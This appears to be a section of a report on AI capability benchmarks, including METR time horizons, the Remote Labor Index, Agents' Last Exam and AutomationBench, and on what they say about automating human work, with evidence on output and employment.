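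When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

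Half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Suppose a model's probability of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(0.7 × log₂(*t*/*h*))),

where *h* is its 50% horizon and 0.7 is an invented figure for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 10 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons too, but not 99% ones, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

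The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough, and the 95% confidence interval for the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, gives results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

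The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

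Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for a machine than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

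Almost all of the original tasks came from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer could check the answers. METR warns that even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. The November update included some tasks without such a test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

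### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI system can complete a freelance job from the client's brief to the finished files. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, that took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The median project takes about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which created the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the system's work with what a paid freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the system's work to be at least as good.

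GPT-5.2, which won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The best rate has since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 of 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the last figure as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. The margin of error for a sample this size is about five percentage points either way. GPT-6 Astra came out too late to be included.

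The failures are often visible to a client. One brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but its prongs were too crude for a jeweller to accept. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, and adjusted it until its results for older models agreed with theirs. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from the human evaluators, apparently because the judge was poor at opening the files in professional software and inspecting them as a client would. It still ranked the models correctly. So an automatic grader may be good enough to show which of two systems is better, but not how much work either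 can take over.

On the freelance projects, models' success rate did not fall as the time a person needed rose. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some that take a person hours, such as digital art. A one-week time horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't mean that a system can do most jobs lasting up to a week.

The index leaves out work that doesn't produce a deliverable, such as managing a shop or teaching a class. Its projects also lean towards design, video and 3D modelling, which require good vision and skill with graphical software. If models are unusually weak at these skills, they may score higher than 15.8% on other remote work.

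### Office processes

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* covers a wider range of professional work, with 55 sub-industries. More than 300 experts helped find and check the tasks. A system passes a task if the outcome meets fixed checks, so it is compared with a specification rather than with a person's work.

The AGI Society's review of GPT-6 Astra included OpenAI's figure of 59.3% on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, an average score that gives partial credit for partly finished tasks. Astra fully passed only 34.2% of the 147 public tasks. The difference matters to an employer because somebody still has to find and redo the parts of an unfinished job that are wrong. On the current version, which has 122 public tasks, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives Astra a pass rate of 42.6% and an average score of 73.1%. The eight-point rise in Astra's pass rate is probably due more to the new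 selection of tasks than to any change in Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current version with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%.

Astra's run on the older leaderboard cost about $1,100, or $7.50 a task. GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2% of the tasks, and its run cost $318, or about $2.20 a task. The price of computing is evidently not the main obstacle to automating this kind of work.

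AutomationBench tests AI systems on routine office work that involves moving information between programs. Zapier, which sells software that connects other companies' programs, released it in April 2026. The tasks are based on workflows that Zapier's customers use in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and personnel (Shepard and Salimans, 2026, *AutomationBench*). A system might have to find the right customer among duplicate records, follow a written policy, send an email and update a calendar. EvalScope's *AutomationBench* lists 600 public tasks and 47 simulated programs. Scores depend only on the final state of the records, so a well-written email gets no credit if it was sent to the wrong customer.

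Collab365's *Zapier launches benchmark revealing AI failures in business workflows* reports that no model succeeded at more than 10% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared. Five months later, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra. This is a large improvement if both figures count only fully completed tasks, but the benchmark also has a partial-credit score, which gives a system 90% for meeting nine of a task's ten conditions. Like Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark has no human comparison group. Office workers also make mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer, and nobody knows what share of these tasks they would complete perfectly.

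### Work inside organisations

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. The models' work was graded by hand against the institute's standard for its own employees, and none met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against it and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of public benchmarks.

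In research tasks, the models showed weaknesses that the benchmarks had missed. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, a task with a clearer end point. One institute's work is a tiny and unusual sample, so these results are weak evidence about the work of accountants or estate agents. But Fable 5.2's 82% includes no task that Epoch could have handed over completely by its own standard, so it would count as zero under the formula for the transferable share.

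OpenAI's own researchers hand over much more work to AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of task, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

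The sample contains only tasks researchers chose to hand over, and their choices change as the systems improve. Suppose agents can do 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If researchers hand over only easy tasks, the success rate is 80%. If they come to trust the agents and add an equal number of hard tasks, the rate falls to 50%, although the agents are doing more work. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence of improvement, but neither figure is the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that an agent could do.

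The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, as much as a very well-paid employee costs. This total includes AI help with work the researcher still does, and OpenAI's own costs differ from list prices, so we cannot tell how much the company spends on each task that no longer needs a person.

### Grading, context and checking

Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work partly because somebody has to be able to grade them. This tends to favour machines, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. In this method, a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. If a system can do 80% of the checkable tasks in a job and 20% of the tasks that are hard to check, and each kind makes up half of the job, the system can do 50% of the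 job. A benchmark made only of the checkable half would put the figure at 80%.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from an official list of occupations, as was done for GDPval and Agents' Last Exam. Their own benchmark covers chip design, quantitative trading and other fields in which they expect the best models to have the most effect. This selection is sensible for someone deciding which model to buy, but it is the wrong sample for estimating how much of all human work a machine can do.

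Most work also depends on things nobody has written down, such as why the last supplier was dropped or which errors the manager cares about. METR's contractors were as new to the tasks as the models were, so a task that took them eight hours might take an experienced employee much less time. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark, and they expect progress on all three to come with gains in real usefulness. But they argue that because the tasks are so self-contained, even a high score would not imply that a machine could do a whole digital profession.

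The lack of context can also make systems look less capable than they are. A new employee gets a few weeks of corrections before anybody judges the results, but models get no such period in any of these benchmarks. Systems that keep notes may or may not close part of the gap with Epoch's staff after a month of feedback.

Someone has to check the system's work. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, the system succeeds with probability *p*, checking takes *c* hours, and the person does the task from scratch after a failure. Handing the task over then takes an average of *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h* hours of human time, so it saves time only if *c* is less than *p* × *h*. For a median freelance project of 11.5 hours and a success rate of 15.8%, checking has to take less than 1 hour and 49 minutes. For a three-hour research task and a success rate of 46%, it has to take less than 1 hour and 23 minutes.

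A one-minute look at the picture of the bathroom would not have caught a fake. Checking properly meant opening the 3D model. In work like this, a system can produce something useful without saving anyone time, because the client has to examine every project to find the sixth that are good. The same success rate would be much more useful in programming, where tests catch many errors automatically.

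### Output and employment

Studies of working programmers show what happens when AI takes over one stage of a longer process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. However, developers can meet an output target partly by splitting one change into two.

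Counts of finished products are harder to inflate than measures of activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce this gap. An increase of 180% means programmers do 2.8 times as much. Suppose writing code was 36% of the work behind each release, and the other 64%, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and fixing, took as long as before. A release would then take 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the original time, so the same team could make 30% more releases. The 36% was chosen to fit the result, so the calculation doesn't prove that a bottleneck caused the gap. Programmers might also have written more code that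 nobody needed. But the calculation shows that a large gain on one task is consistent with a small gain in output, so the gain on the task is a poor guide to the gain in output unless someone also measures the rest of the work.

The effects on employment are smaller still. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the world's call centres had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

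The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026) that outsourcing firms in the Philippines, which answers calls for much of the English-speaking world, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's association. Call-centre jobs could still be falling worldwide, because the association's figure includes bookkeeping and other business services, and companies may be moving work to the Philippines to save money. The association also has an interest in describing a healthy industry.

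Neither figure shows what chatbots can do. If they could handle half of all calls, employment might still fall by only 5% in the first few years, because companies have contracts to honour and systems to replace. It could also fall by 5% if interest rates rose and companies cut spending on service. The Philippine growth could have occurred even if chatbots were capable, provided few firms had adopted them yet.

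Announced job cuts are also hard to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which companies attributed more than 100,000 cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. The count relies on the companies' own explanations, but some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may cut jobs because of AI without saying so.

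Meanwhile, demand moves to other work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. The Remote Labor Index keeps testing AI systems on the same 240 projects, which suits a fixed basket of work, but those projects will become less and less like the work clients order.

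### What the formula still lacks

Each part of the formula for the transferable share has some evidence behind it, but no study has put the parts together.

| Part of the formula | What researchers have measured | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | hours and pay by occupation, and unpaid hours in time-use surveys | success rates for a sample of work drawn in proportion to those hours |
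| Quality | comparisons with experienced professionals, or fixed checks | comparisons with the median worker across whole jobs |
| No human help | single tasks and freelance projects done alone | months in a job, with the corrections a new employee gets |
| Cost | budgets and list prices for computing | the cost of producing the computing power, with checking and failed attempts included |
| New work | demand for new kinds of freelance project | success on work that arose after the developers fixed the system |

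The gap in the first row matters most because it covers every task without a digital product. Suppose work that a person can do entirely at a computer makes up 40% of all human hours, paid and unpaid. This work would add 0.06 to the transferable share if a system could take over 16% of it, as the freelance projects might suggest, and 0.28 if a system could take over 71%, as GDPval might suggest.

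Neither rate really belongs in the formula, since tying with a professional on one attempt doesn't show that a system can do a task reliably. But the remaining 60% of hours adds more uncertainty than the disagreement between the two benchmarks. A system that could do none of that work would have a transferable share of at most 0.28, and one that could do half of it would have a share of at least 0.36. Only the second could come near OpenAI's "most". None of the studies described here tested a model on cleaning a house, repairing a roof or looking after a child.
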